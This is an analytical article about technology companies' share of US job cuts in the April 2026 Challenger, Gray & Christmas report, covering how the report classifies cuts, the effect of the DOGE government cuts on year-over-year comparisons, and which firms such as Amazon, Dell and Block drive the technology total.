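# Technology's share of US job cuts in the April 2026 Challenger report

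## What does the Challenger report count as a job cut?

The Challenger report is a monthly count of the job cuts that US-based employers say they plan to make. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that sells career services to companies laying people off, compiles and publishes it. The May 2026 edition (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, *Challenger Report*, 2026) put April's announced cuts at 83,387, of which technology companies accounted for 33,361, or 40%. From January through April, technology companies announced 85,411 cuts, a third more than in the same months of 2025, while the total for all industries fell to 300,749. How far readers can rely on the 40% figure depends on what the firm counts as a job cut and how it assigns employers to industries.

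### The firm and its series

Outplacement is coaching and job-search help that an employer buys for the people it dismisses. James E. Challenger lost his own job in 1961 and five years later founded what Challenger, Gray & Christmas describes as the country's first outplacement firm. The firm still sells these services, so it benefits from attention to layoffs. Statistical Ideas' *difficulties w job cut data* (2014), a blog post by a former trader, remarked on how effectively the firm markets the report, which comes out just before the government's monthly employment figures. None of this shows that the numbers are too high, but outsiders can do little to check them, because the firm prints totals by industry, state and reason and names only some of the employers. The April edition doesn't give enough detail for anyone to reconstruct the figure of 33,361.

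The firm's historical table gives quarterly figures from 1989, and the average for 1989 to 2025 is 752,194 cuts a year. (*Layoff Announcements* (2026), a post on the economics blog Econbrowser, mentions quarterly data back to 1984.) The earliest figures are somewhat doubtful. The jump from 9,850 cuts in the first quarter of 1989 to 107,052 in the first quarter of 1990 looks more like wider coverage than a sudden collapse in employment. The total for 1992 is a round 500,000, which Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026) marks as an estimate.

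### Where the announcements come from

Many investors learn about the series from a short note by the data provider Econoday, which CME Group (2026) carries on its website. The note is wrong about the series as a whole when it traces the count to mass-layoff data from state labor departments and calls it "basically a rehash of the weekly jobless claims report".

Challenger, Gray & Christmas always refers to cuts that employers "announced". In one case, in its *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026), the firm used a press release from the nurses' union and an article on the news site Gothamist as evidence that Montefiore, a Bronx hospital system, had eliminated 12 nursing positions after adopting new software. Statistical Ideas described much the same procedure in 2014, in which the firm gathers company news and tabulates it by place and industry.

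Some of the entries also could not have come from jobless claims. The November *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) cites a plan by Procter & Gamble to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and nobody can yet have claimed unemployment benefits for a job that will disappear in 2029. The Bureau of Labor Statistics based its official mass-layoff statistics on employers covered by state unemployment insurance and sorted them by the government's standard industry codes, whereas Challenger uses 30 industries of its own.

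Econoday may be right to a small extent. US law requires many employers to give advance warning of large layoffs. States publish these warnings, called WARN notices, and Challenger may well read them. Its monthly reports don't list their sources, so how much the notices contribute to its count is unknown.

Each monthly total comes from a modest number of announcements. According to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025), the firm tracked nearly 450 separate plans that October and roughly 350 in March 2025, although March had far more job cuts (275,240 against 153,074). A few very large employers can therefore change the total substantially. Small cuts enter the count when somebody publicizes them, as at Montefiore, but presumably not otherwise.

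### Plans and completed cuts

An announced job cut is a reduction that an employer has said it plans. As Econoday warns, the employer may carry it out over weeks or months, achieve it by leaving vacant posts unfilled, or drop it altogether. The firm enters the full figure in the month of the announcement. It explains in a footnote to its July and August editions that some employers give a range or a plan spread over several years, and that it "records the announced figure". It does not say which end of a range it uses. Procter & Gamble's plan, for example, was a range of percentages with a deadline four years away, and Blumenfeld does not give the number of jobs the firm entered for it.

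The count also includes people who leave by choice. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *May 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) states in a footnote that some reductions are workers who will take early retirement or other special terms. The firm listed 9,295 cuts in April 2026, 11% of the month's total, under voluntary severance and buyouts, compared with 1,295 in all of 2025. The number of employees who accept a buyout may turn out higher or lower than the employer expected.

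Challenger does not seem to revise its monthly totals after publishing them. O'Reilly's *Corporate Layoff Announcements*, an older handbook entry, states that the firm makes no revisions to past data. The 2026 reports are consistent with this, since January's total is 108,435 in both the first report of the year and the August one. If an employer announced cuts in January and dropped the plan in June, those cuts would still be in January's total.

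News coverage often treats announced job cuts as layoffs that have already occurred. The Washington Examiner's *US employers hit two-decade high in October job cuts* (2025) described the firm's October 2025 total as at least 153,074 job cuts that "happened" that month, and CBS News' *Layoffs soared in October to their highest for the month* also presented the figure as layoffs. Fact-checkers at Econofact pointed out that announced cuts may differ from the layoffs that occur.

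A quarter with many announced job cuts gives some warning of actual layoffs across the economy. Econbrowser compared announced cuts with layoffs in JOLTS, the government's monthly survey of job openings, hires and separations, using quarterly data that left out the pandemic. It used a Granger causality test, which checks whether past values of one series improve a forecast of another beyond what the second series' own past provides. The test rejected, at the 1% level, the hypothesis that announcements add nothing to a forecast of layoffs. It does not measure what share of planned cuts are carried out, and it does not cover any single industry.

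The series is not seasonally adjusted either, so Econbrowser had to adjust it before running the test. Between 1989 and 2025, first quarters averaged 207,756 cuts and third quarters 176,025. The seasonal pattern has also changed, with the fourth-quarter average falling from 74,733 cuts a month in 2003 to 2013 to 42,927 in the following decade. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, attributes that decline to companies avoiding layoffs before the holidays. Some of April's 38% rise over March may therefore be seasonal, and a comparison with the same month of other years is safer.

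### One employer, one industry

Challenger assigns each employer to one industry and counts all of its job cuts there, whatever work the affected people do. A recruiting job cut at a software company counts under Technology, and a programming job cut at a bank counts under Financial. FinTech, Telecommunications and Electronics are separate categories from Technology.

Technology's share of job cuts can depend heavily on which industry a company is assigned to. For January 2026, Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) lists 16,000 corporate job cuts at Amazon under Technology, where they made up most of the industry's 22,291. It lists 30,000 cuts at the parcel carrier UPS under Transportation, although UPS was cutting those jobs because it was retreating from Amazon deliveries. Technology's share of all January cuts was therefore 21%. It would have been 6% if the firm had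 counted Amazon as a retailer, or 48% if it had also counted the UPS cuts under Technology alongside Amazon's. The firm's choice is defensible, since Amazon runs a very large cloud-computing business, but those 16,000 jobs make up nearly a fifth of the 85,411 Technology cuts reported in May.

The firm has also moved both companies between industry categories. For October 2025 it recorded 47,878 cuts under Warehousing and only 215 under Transportation. It did not name UPS, but Georgia, where UPS has its headquarters, had 46,710 cuts that month, and Warehousing was the only industry with a total that large. UPS's cuts were almost certainly counted under Warehousing then and under Transportation three months later.

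The hiring tables in the October 2025 edition contain a similar switch for Amazon. The company planned to hire 250,000 seasonal workers that autumn, and Technology's hiring plans for October came to 250,466, so people hired to pack holiday parcels counted as Technology hires. Amazon had announced the same number a year earlier, but Technology's hiring plans for the first ten months of 2024 came to only 14,059. Retail's total, 535,960, was the only one large enough to include Amazon's seasonal workers that year.

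| Announcement | Jobs | Industry | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon seasonal hiring, 2024 | 250,000 | Retail | Inference from industry totals |
| UPS seasonal hiring, 2024 | 125,000 | Transportation | Inference from industry totals |
| Amazon seasonal hiring, 2025 | 250,000 | Technology | Inference from industry totals |
| UPS cuts, October 2025 | Most of 47,878 | Warehousing | Inference from industry and state totals |
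| Amazon cuts, January 2026 | 16,000 | Technology | The firm names the company |
| UPS cuts, January 2026 | 30,000 | Transportation | The firm names the company |

These moves distort comparisons between years. Blumenfeld reports that Transportation cuts through November 2026 were up 172%, from 16,777 to 45,685, and that Warehousing cuts were down 77%. Moving even 40,000 of the October 2025 cuts from Warehousing to Transportation would turn the rise in Transportation into a fall. The tables don't show whether Amazon's job cuts were reclassified along with its seasonal hiring, which is a reason for caution about Technology's share in earlier years.

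### One stated reason

The report also lists every cut under a single reason, and the reasons add up to the month's total. The categories closely follow what employers say. August 2026, for example, has a line for "Cattle Shortage", with 2,500 cuts, after the meat producer Tyson blamed one. The report lists UPS's 30,000 cuts under "Contract Loss", even though, by the firm's account, UPS itself had severed ties with Amazon.

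The firm also uses judgment in assigning reasons. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had said that AI would cost jobs in the coming years, but Andy Challenger thought the January cuts were due more to over-hiring and surplus layers of management. The firm attributed 7,624 cuts to AI that month, too few to include Amazon's 16,000. At Montefiore, the union blamed AI and hospital leaders called that misleading, so the firm chose an intermediate category, "Technological Update (possibly AI)". When an employer has several motives, the firm still lists the cuts under one reason, usually the one the employer gave publicly.

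### Where the jobs are

The firm assigns job cuts to the location given in the announcement, which may be the layoff site or the company's headquarters. Large national plans tend to be counted at headquarters, so the state figures are a poor guide to where people will lose their jobs. Georgia went from 267 cuts in January 2025 to 31,415 in January 2026, nearly all of which must be from UPS, which is based there but has drivers and sorters in every state. Washington, Amazon's home state, rose from 2,667 to 19,526. The most extreme case is the District of Columbia, which had 303,778 cuts in 2025, the year of the large federal workforce reductions, although most federal employees work elsewhere. Ohio, where Procter & Gamble is based, led all states in November 2026 with 15,790.

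The same rule matters for cuts outside the United States. The firm describes its subject as job cuts by "U.S.-based employers", which specifies the employer's location but not the jobs'. In its January, May, July and August 2026 editions, it does not disclose whether it removes foreign jobs from a multinational's announcement. The state tables have no line for cuts abroad, and their regional totals add up to the full national figure, so the firm either leaves foreign jobs out or assigns them to the state where the company has its headquarters. An unknown part of the 33,361 Technology cuts may be jobs outside the United States, since the sector's largest employers have staff in many countries.

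## How large was technology's share in April, and how unusual was it?

Technology companies accounted for four in ten of the job cuts announced in April 2026, based on the industry to which Challenger, Gray & Christmas assigned each employer. The firm's report for May gives the clearest breakdown, listing April's figures for all 30 industries next to May's. The April figures add up to exactly 83,387 job cuts.

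| Industry | Cuts announced in April 2026 | Share of all cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 33,361 | 40.0% |
| Government | 9,149 | 11.0% |
| Warehousing | 5,743 | 6.9% |
| Services | 4,110 | 4.9% |
| Education | 3,793 | 4.5% |
| Health Care/Products | 3,642 | 4.4% |
| All other industries | 23,589 | 28.3% |
| Total | 83,387 | 100% |

Technology companies announced 33,361 of the 83,387 job cuts in April, or 40.0%. CME Group (2026) gives the same percentage in its note on the April report. Technology had 3.6 times as many cuts as government, which ranked second, and slightly more than the next seven industries combined (32,525). Only FinTech and Legal had no cuts.

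Leaving out federal, state and local government cuts reduces the total to 74,238 and raises technology's share to 44.9%. That is closer to technology's share of planned private-sector cuts, though Education presumably includes some public schools and universities. The adjustment matters more for April than for most months of 2026 because government bodies announced more cuts than in any month since March 2025, as Blumenfeld noted.

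A broader definition of technology would hardly change the April figure. Adding Telecommunications (412 cuts) and Electronics (319) brings the share to 40.9%, and FinTech adds nothing. In May, however, FinTech companies announced 5,731 cuts, and including all three categories would raise the share from 39.4% to 45.8%. Technology's highest monthly share of 2026 was therefore in April under the firm's definition, but in May under the broader one.

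The share was also well above its level a year earlier. Technology companies announced 27,021 cuts in April 2025 (the total through April minus the first-quarter figure), or 26% of that month's 105,441. By April 2026, technology's monthly cuts had risen by 23%, while cuts in all other industries had fallen by 36%, from 78,420 to 50,026. If the other industries had announced as many cuts as in April 2025, technology's share in April 2026 would have been 30%, so most of the increase from 26% to 40% came from the decline in other industries.

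### Two errors in the coverage

April's total was 83,387, not the 88,387 that some outlets printed. The industry figures are inconsistent with the higher number, and the running total rose by 83,387, from 217,362 at the end of March to 300,749 at the end of April. Using the wrong total would slightly lower technology's share, to 37.7%.

Other publishers fairly often miscopy figures from this series. Trading Economics' *October US Job Cuts Reach 22-Year High* gives 33,553 cuts for December 2025, but Challenger's own tables show 35,553. The October 2025 note from CME Group (2025) gives 153,064 at the top and the correct figure, 153,074, in the text. It is therefore safer to calculate a share using the sector figure and the total from Challenger's tables.

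The other error is to read a loosely worded sentence in the firm's release as a ranking of all months. Blumenfeld called April's total "the third highest since 2009", but the ranking covers only Aprils. The two higher totals Blumenfeld named were April 2025, with 105,441 cuts, and April 2020, with 671,129. Seven of the fifteen months before April 2026 had higher totals, including January 2026 with 108,435, and so did May 2026. April 2026 was still high by long-run standards, at 38% above the average of about 60,400 cuts a month for second quarters from 1989 to 2025.

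### Earlier peaks

April's 40% was not a record, since technology's share was 52% in August 2024. Technology companies announced 39,563 cuts that month, a figure Challenger, Gray & Christmas mentioned when comparing it with May 2026. *September Job Cuts Fall 37% From August* (2025) lists 174,597 cuts across all industries for the third quarter of 2024 and 72,821 for September, and *July 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) lists 25,885 for July 2024. Subtracting the July and September figures from the quarterly total leaves 75,891 cuts for August.

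Technology job cuts totaled 38,242 in May 2026, about 1,300 fewer than in August 2024. Andy Challenger seems to have overlooked August 2024 when he called May technology's "steepest month of cuts since early 2023" in the release that gives the May figure.

Technology's share of job cuts was higher in August 2024 than in April 2026. Technology companies announced about 6,200 more cuts in August 2024, and all other industries together announced fewer, 36,328 compared with 50,026 in April 2026.

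Early 2023 is the more interesting comparison because the cuts lasted longer. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *March 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) puts technology's cuts in the first quarter of 2023 at 102,391, or 38% of the 270,416 cuts across all industries. In the first quarter of 2026, technology companies announced 52,050 of 217,362 cuts, or 24%. Technology cuts averaged 34,130 a month in the first quarter of 2023, slightly more than in April 2026. They then fell quickly, to 11,553 in April 2023, which brought the total for the year so far to 113,944.

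The quarterly figure doesn't show whether technology's share exceeded 40% in January, February or March 2023. At least one of those months must have reached 38%, because the quarter's share is a weighted average of the monthly shares. Monthly shares usually vary by more than a couple of points within a quarter, so one of them probably passed 40%.

The firm's 2026 reports repeat only the total for November 2022, 76,835 cuts, which Blumenfeld uses as a benchmark for November 2026. Technology companies would have had to announce about 30,700 of those cuts to match their April 2026 share. They may well have announced more, since several of the industry's largest companies carried out mass layoffs in autumn 2022.

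In the downturn year of 2001, employers announced 1,956,876 cuts, or about 163,000 a month, nearly twice the total for April 2026. The firm's historical table does not break these down by industry. To make up 40% of the 2001 total, technology companies would have had to announce about 783,000 cuts, more than four times as many as they announced from January through November 2026. A share that large seems implausible for the full year, particularly if telecommunications and electronics companies are counted separately, but technology's share could have been far above its average in single months.

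Challenger may have moved Amazon from Retail to Technology since 2023, which makes the comparison with that year somewhat uncertain. Counting Amazon's January 2026 cuts under Retail would lower technology's share for the first quarter of 2026 from 24% to 17%. If Challenger did count Amazon as a retailer in 2023, the gap between the first-quarter shares, 38% in 2023 and 24% in 2026, would be wider under a consistent classification.

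The monthly share was much lower in 2025, ranging from 3% in June to 26% in April over the nine months from March through November. This was partly because the totals were large. In March 2025 technology companies announced 15,055 cuts, 5% of a total that government cuts had raised to 275,240. Excluding government cuts, the share was 26%.

October 2025 is the closest match to April 2026 in number of technology cuts. Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 33,281 that month, 80 fewer than in April 2026. But technology's share was 22%, because employers in other industries announced almost 120,000 cuts. Warehousing had the largest share that month, at 31.3%, according to CME Group.

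### The share through November 2026

Technology's share rose every month from January to April 2026, stayed almost level in May, and then fell to 12% by August.

| Month of 2026 | Technology | Other industries | All cuts | Technology's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 22,291 | 86,144 | 108,435 | 21% |
| February | 11,039 | 37,268 | 48,307 | 23% |
| March | 18,720 | 41,900 | 60,620 | 31% |
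| April | 33,361 | 50,026 | 83,387 | 40% |
| May | 38,242 | 58,764 | 97,006 | 39% |
| June | 15,503 | 30,346 | 45,849 | 34% |
| July | 9,867 | 23,562 | 33,429 | 30% |
| August | 6,103 | 46,778 | 52,881 | 12% |
| September | 10,799 | 32,482 | 43,281 | 25% |
| October | 5,576 | 38,418 | 43,994 | 13% |
| November | 6,949 | 68,372 | 75,321 | 9% |
| January to November | 178,450 | 514,060 | 692,510 | 26% |

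The September figures come from *美国9月企业裁员人数创四年同期新低，但招聘意愿降至十五年同期低谷* (李, 2026), a Chinese news report on the firm's release. October's technology figure is Blumenfeld's total of 178,450 through November minus the figures for the other ten months. The result should be reliable, because the monthly totals for all industries add up exactly to the published 692,510.

April stands out because of technology companies, which announced 33,361 job cuts, about double their average of 16,223 for the eleven months. Cuts in the other industries were a little above average, at 50,026 compared with 46,733.

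Technology's share can be high even when the number of technology cuts is small. In July it was 30%, nearly the same as in March, although there were about half as many technology cuts. The shares were similar because total job cuts were also lower in July, which Challenger, Gray & Christmas noted had the fewest cuts in two years.

Two changes contributed about equally to the drop in Technology's share from 30% in July to 12% in August. Technology's cuts fell by 38%, which alone would have lowered the share to 21%, and cuts in other industries doubled. According to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, Consumer Products led in August with 10,057 cuts, followed by Food with 7,982 and then Technology. Technology was behind Transportation in January but led every month from February through July.

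November's 9% was the lowest share of the year so far, mainly because technology companies were announcing far fewer cuts than in the spring. They averaged about 7,400 a month from August through November, compared with 35,800 in April and May. Other industries again announced many cuts, but this explains only a small part of the low share. Consumer Products companies announced 16,807, their highest monthly total since at least 2012, and insurers announced 5,711, the most on record for their industry. If Consumer Products companies had announced only 2,304 cuts, as they did in November 2025, technology's share would have been 11%.

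Technology still had the most job cuts of any industry, with 178,450 through November, 3.5 times the 51,131 in Consumer Products, the next industry. But 40% of technology's cuts came in April and May, and its share of all cuts in the other nine months combined was 21%. Its share of the year-to-date total peaked at 31.4% at the end of June and then fell every month, so later reports give lower figures for its share of 2026 cuts.

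### How one or two announcements move the share

Technology's share was 21% in January, but it would have been 7% without Amazon's job-cut announcement that month and 28% without UPS's.

Most of March's 18,720 technology cuts also came from one company, Dell, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which relied on the computer maker's annual filing. Without Dell, technology's share would have been at most 18%, rather than the 31% that the published figures give. The filing date probably determined which month the cuts were counted in, regardless of when Dell made them.

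The state figures suggest that April was similar. By subtraction, Texas had 19,712 cuts in April, nearly a quarter of the national total. It had only 1,560 in January and February together, 15,793 in March, and 2,015 in May. The firm tends to count large national plans at headquarters, so jumps of this size usually point to one or two very large employers. In May, California's cuts jumped to 35,101, from 8,645 in April. Some of these cuts may be outside technology, but no other industry was large enough to produce either jump by itself.

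A large layoff plan in another industry can lower technology's share. Warehousing companies announced 22,050 cuts in April 2025, compared with 5,743 in April 2026. That drop accounts for more than half of the decline in cuts outside technology between the two months. Cuts in Georgia, where UPS is based, rose from 564 through March 2025 to 26,354 through May, so UPS very probably accounted for most of the warehousing cuts that April. If warehousing cuts in April 2025 had been at their 2026 level, technology's share that month would have been 30% instead of 26%.

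At April's level, a technology company's announcement moves technology's share 1.5 times as much as an announcement of the same size in another industry. Another 10,000 cuts that month would have raised the share from 40% to 46% if a technology company had announced them, or lowered it to 36% if a retailer had. Timing affects comparisons between neighboring months even more. If a technology company had delayed announcing 10,000 cuts from late April until early May, the share would have been 32% in April and 45% in May, with the same total number of job cuts over the two months.

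Quarterly shares are less sensitive to such accidents. In the second quarter of 2026, technology companies announced 87,106 of 226,242 cuts, or 38.5%. In the first quarter of 2023, they announced about 15,000 more cuts, and their share was 37.9%. Job cuts were thus about as concentrated in technology in the spring of 2026 as in early 2023. Technology's share was high in all three months of the 2026 quarter and highest in April.

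## Were total job cuts down 10% or 50% from 2025?

Both figures are correct, but the 50% drop includes government cuts and the 10% drop doesn't. Employers announced 300,749 job cuts from January through April 2026, down 50% from 602,493 in the same months of 2025. Excluding government, cuts fell 9.7%, from 320,266 to 289,330. The two figures differ because the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's drive to shrink the federal workforce, made government by far the largest source of announced cuts in early 2025.

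### Where the 10% comes from

The 50% figure is in the headline of Blumenfeld's release on the April data, and most coverage repeated it. The 10% figure appears in Business Report's *AI isn't crushing the labor market* (2026), a short summary of a Wall Street Journal article. According to the summary, companies announced roughly 300,000 layoffs in the first four months of the year, down 10% from 2025.

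The 10% fall doesn't fit the 300,000 total, because it would put the 2025 total at about 333,000, and Challenger published no such total. Most likely the Journal compared the totals excluding government, and the summary put the resulting percentage next to the total for all employers. This is an inference, because Business Report never mentions leaving out government, though it describes its subject as "overall corporate layoffs". CME Group printed both totals excluding government in its note on the April data, so at least one other publisher made the same comparison.

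Other ways of removing the federal cuts give smaller declines. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *April 2025 Job Cuts Plunge* (2025) attributes 283,172 cuts to "DOGE Actions" and another 6,945, mostly at non-profits and educational institutions, to "DOGE Downstream Impact".

| Cuts left out of both years | January–April 2025 | January–April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 602,493 | 300,749 | −50.1% |
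| All government cuts | 320,266 | 289,330 | −9.7% |
| DOGE Actions | 319,321 | 300,749 | −5.8% |
| DOGE Actions and DOGE Downstream Impact | 312,376 | 299,923 | −4.0% |

Only the total excluding government gives a decline that rounds to 10%, which makes the inference about the Journal's figure fairly safe.

The decline is larger on that measure because government bodies were also cutting jobs in 2026. They announced 11,419 cuts through April, 9,149 of them in April. By subtraction, the District of Columbia had 8,768 cuts that month. Both April figures are close to the month's 9,295 voluntary departures, so a single federal buyout probably explains most of each. Excluding government therefore removes a new federal reduction from the 2026 total as well as the DOGE cuts from the 2025 total.

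### The DOGE cuts

Government bodies announced 282,227 cuts from January through April 2025, and Challenger, Gray & Christmas attributed all but 775 of them to DOGE. More than three-quarters, 216,915, came in March. Government cuts fell by 270,808 from 2025 to 2026, which was 90% of the drop across all employers.

Bloomberg Government's *DOGE-Related Plans to Cut Jobs Top 280,000 in Challenger Report* (2025) described the DOGE figure as including both federal workers and contractors, at 27 agencies. Contractors generally work for private companies, so the total excluding government probably omits some private-sector job cuts. Challenger doesn't give a number for them.

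### Almost all of the 10% fall came in April

Excluding government, employers announced nearly as many job cuts in the first quarter of 2026 as in the first quarter of 2025. Their cuts through April were 10% lower than a year earlier, and April alone accounted for 28,421 of the 30,936 fewer cuts.

| Period | All cuts, 2025 | All cuts, 2026 | Change | Excluding government, 2025 | Excluding government, 2026 | Change |
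|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 497,052 | 217,362 | −56% | 217,607 | 215,092 | −1% |
| April | 105,441 | 83,387 | −21% | 102,659 | 74,238 | −28% |
| January–April | 602,493 | 300,749 | −50% | 320,266 | 289,330 | −10% |
| May | 93,816 | 97,006 | +3% | 91,216 | 92,507 | +1% |
| January–May | 696,309 | 397,755 | −43% | 411,482 | 381,837 | −7% |

In Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Layoffs Rise 25% to 60,620 in March* (2026), Andy Challenger said that without the federal layoffs, cuts in 2026 were "closely following the pattern of 2025". His comment was therefore accurate when the firm published it. A month later, CME Group still described the underlying pace in the two years as similar, which is reasonable for the four months together but not for April alone.

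DOGE does not explain April's fall, however. The markets website investingLive (2026) wrote that the drop from April 2025 owed much to DOGE, but Challenger attributed only 2,919 cuts to DOGE Actions that month, since the large federal announcements had come in February and March. Government cuts were higher in April 2026 than a year earlier, so the April decline is steeper without them, at 28% instead of 21%. Much of that decline came from warehousing.

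### Retail made early 2025 unusual too

Early 2025 was unusual even without the government cuts. Retailers announced 64,319 cuts from January through April 2025, about four times the 16,232 announced in the same months of 2024. In the same months of 2026, they announced only 10,065. We calculated that figure by subtracting May's cuts from the total through May in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *AI Drives May Cuts to 97,006, Highest May Total Since 2020* (2026).

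Bankruptcies probably explain much of the drop in retail cuts. The firm attributed 35,172 cuts to bankruptcy in February 2025, and retailers announced 45,375 cuts in January and February of that year. A change in how the firm classifies Amazon could explain only a little of the drop, because Washington, Amazon's home state, had only 5,905 cuts across all industries in the first quarter of 2025, when retailers nationwide announced 57,084.

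Retail's decline of 54,254 was larger than the whole decline in private cuts outside technology, which was 52,229. If retail is set aside along with technology and government, announced cuts rose by 1%, from 191,829 to 193,854. Within that group, large changes nearly canceled out:

- Transportation cuts rose from 5,679 to 33,479, mostly because of UPS's 30,000 in January.
- Education rose from 7,243 to 15,260, and health care from 19,494 to 27,162.
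- Warehousing fell from 30,057 to 10,512.
- Services fell from 21,781 to 10,797, and telecommunications from 10,135 to 1,754.

The 10% decline is weak evidence that private employers in general had become less inclined to cut jobs. Without UPS's announcement in January 2026, the decline would have been 19%. If retailers had announced only as many cuts in early 2025 as in early 2024, the total excluding government would have risen by 6% in 2026.

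### What the choice does to technology's share

Technology's share of all cuts from January through April rose from 10.6% in 2025 to 28.4% in 2026. Excluding government cuts, it rose from 20.0% to 29.5%. The two 2026 shares are almost the same because government cuts were small that year, so excluding them mainly changes the 2025 share. Technology's share of all cuts nearly tripled, but about half of that increase came from the disappearance of the DOGE cuts.

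Technology's share rose from 20.0% to 29.5% for two reasons. Private cuts outside technology fell by 20%, from 256,148 to 203,919, and cuts announced by technology companies rose by 33%, from 64,118 to 85,411. If technology cuts had stayed at their 2025 level, the decline elsewhere would have raised the share to 23.9%. On this calculation, the decline elsewhere contributed 3.9 percentage points and the increase in technology cuts contributed 5.6.

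The split depends somewhat on which change is counted first. If technology's increase comes first, it lifts the share to 25.0%, and the decline elsewhere adds the remaining 4.5 points. Technology's increase therefore accounts for 53% to 59% of the rise in its share. Nearly all of the rest comes from the decline in retail cuts, since other private cuts barely changed in total.

Excluding government, technology's share of job cuts rose from 26.3% in April 2025 to 44.9% in April 2026. Most of that increase came from a 46% fall in private cuts outside technology, which would have raised the share to 39.8% even if technology's cuts had not changed. Over the four months, however, the increase in technology's own cuts was the larger cause.

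### Comparing 2026 with 2024

Comparing 2026 with 2024 also avoids the effect of the DOGE cuts in 2025. In June, Challenger, Gray & Christmas said 2026 was "running roughly even with 2024". Employers had announced 397,755 cuts through May 2026, 3% more than the 385,859 through May 2024.

The 2024 figures also include 36,195 government cuts through April. The District of Columbia had 34,120 cuts in those months, so most of the government cuts were probably federal. Excluding government cuts from both years, the total for January through April 2026 was 1% higher than for the same months of 2024.

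| January–April | All cuts | Excluding government | Technology | Technology's share of all cuts | Technology's share excluding government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 322,043 | 285,848 | 47,436 | 14.7% | 16.6% |
| 2025 | 602,493 | 320,266 | 64,118 | 10.6% | 20.0% |
| 2026 | 300,749 | 289,330 | 85,411 | 28.4% | 29.5% |

Technology's share of all cuts fell between 2024 and 2025 even though technology companies announced 35% more cuts. Its share of cuts outside government rose in both years, which better reflects what was happening in the industry.

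The comparison with 2024 also makes the rise in technology's share look more like a result of increased technology cuts. Technology cuts were 80% higher in early 2026 than in early 2024, while other private cuts were 14% lower. The decline elsewhere alone would have raised technology's share only from 16.6% to 18.9%. The increase in technology cuts accounts for the remaining 10.6 points. Early 2024 may also have been unusual, but it had neither the DOGE cuts nor the retail losses of early 2025.

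### Which comparison to use

The 50% figure is the drop from a year earlier in job cuts announced by all employers, including the federal government. It is the right figure for describing the total burden of announced cuts, but a poor guide to business conditions, because nine-tenths of the drop came from government.

The total excluding government is the better measure of cuts by private employers, but its 10% decline should be labeled as covering only January through April. By Blumenfeld's count, total cuts through November were down 41%, and government cuts were down 92% to 23,794. Excluding government, cuts were down between 22% and 25%, with the range due to rounding in the 92% figure. That is more than double the decline through April, partly because the comparison by then included the very large October 2025 total.

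Technology's share of non-government cuts is the most useful measure of concentration, preferably with figures for both 2024 and 2025. Checking whether technology companies were cutting more jobs than before doesn't require a total. Their announced cuts were up 33% through April and 16% through November.

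## Which companies made up the technology total?

Amazon, Block, Dell, Oracle and Microsoft probably account for 62% to 75% of the 85,411 job cuts that technology companies announced from January through April 2026. Challenger, Gray & Christmas published a figure for only one company in this total, Amazon, with 16,000 cuts. The firm named Dell without giving a number, and Blumenfeld's release about April named no technology company. Figures for the other companies have to come from their own announcements, news reports and Challenger's tables by industry, state and reason.

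| Company | Date | Jobs | Scope | Type | Month Challenger probably counted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | January | 16,000 | Corporate staff, no US breakdown | Layoffs | January |
| Block | Late February | More than 4,000 | About 40% of all staff | Layoffs | February |
| Dell | March | About 9,400 to 15,800 (inference) | Probably worldwide | Past reduction disclosed in a filing | March |
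| Oracle | From late March | No total at the time | Worldwide | Layoffs | April |
| Microsoft | April 23 | About 8,750 eligible | US | Buyout offer | April |
| Meta | April 23 | About 8,000 | 10% of all staff | Planned layoffs | May |
| Snap | April | 16% of staff | Worldwide | Layoffs | April |

### January through March

Small (2026), in *For the First Time, Microsoft Is Offering Voluntary Retirement*, wrote that Amazon had eliminated 30,000 jobs in two rounds "this year", which would nearly double its share of the technology total of 85,411. Challenger's state tables show too few cuts for a second round that large. Washington, where Challenger probably counts most of Amazon's corporate cuts, had 1,221 cuts in February, 1,281 in March and 9,646 in April. Amazon almost certainly made 14,000 of the 30,000 cuts in October 2025.

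*She joined Block to build AI. Weeks later, AI cost her job* (Estrada, 2026) reported that Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, cut more than 4,000 jobs in late February. Challenger probably counted these cuts under Technology, because CFO Dive (2026), a trade publication for finance executives, names Block among the technology companies behind the total for January and February. FinTech seems the natural category for a payments company, but Challenger must have put Block elsewhere, since it recorded only 110 FinTech cuts in February and 502 in March.

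On that reading, Block's layoffs made up at least 36% of the 11,039 technology cuts that Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cut Announcement Report* (2026) lists for February. If Challenger had counted Block under FinTech, technology's share of that month's cuts would have been about 15% instead of 23%.

Some coverage of the spring layoffs also named the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the payments company PayPal. Challenger counted no FinTech cuts in April, so neither company can be in that month's FinTech figure. Cuts by either company may well be part of May's FinTech figure of 5,731, but Challenger doesn't name the companies, and Block's case suggests it sometimes counts a payments company under Technology.

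Challenger, Gray & Christmas reported that Dell made up most of the 18,720 technology cuts in March, which puts Dell's cuts at about 9,400 or more. If Challenger assigned them all to Texas, where Dell has its headquarters, they numbered at most 15,793, the state's total for all industries that month.

Dell's fiscal year ends around the end of January, so most of the Dell employees counted in the March 2026 cuts had probably left during 2025. Without Dell, technology cuts through April would have been up only 9% to 19% from 2025, instead of 33%.

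Atlassian, which makes workplace software, also announced cuts in March, and Meta was cutting jobs at Reality Labs, its virtual-reality division. Challenger mentioned the Reality Labs cuts without giving a number and didn't mention Atlassian. Any cuts Challenger recorded for either are among the 16,000 to 23,000 first-quarter technology cuts left after subtracting those at Amazon, Block and Dell.

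### The April cuts by state

The April figures for all states, obtained by subtraction from Challenger's March and May tables, add up to exactly 83,387.

| Cuts in all industries | January | February | March | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 954 | 606 | 15,793 | 19,712 | 2,015 |
| Washington | 19,526 | 1,221 | 1,281 | 9,646 | 2,214 |
| California | 8,286 | 17,997 | 6,929 | 8,645 | 35,101 |

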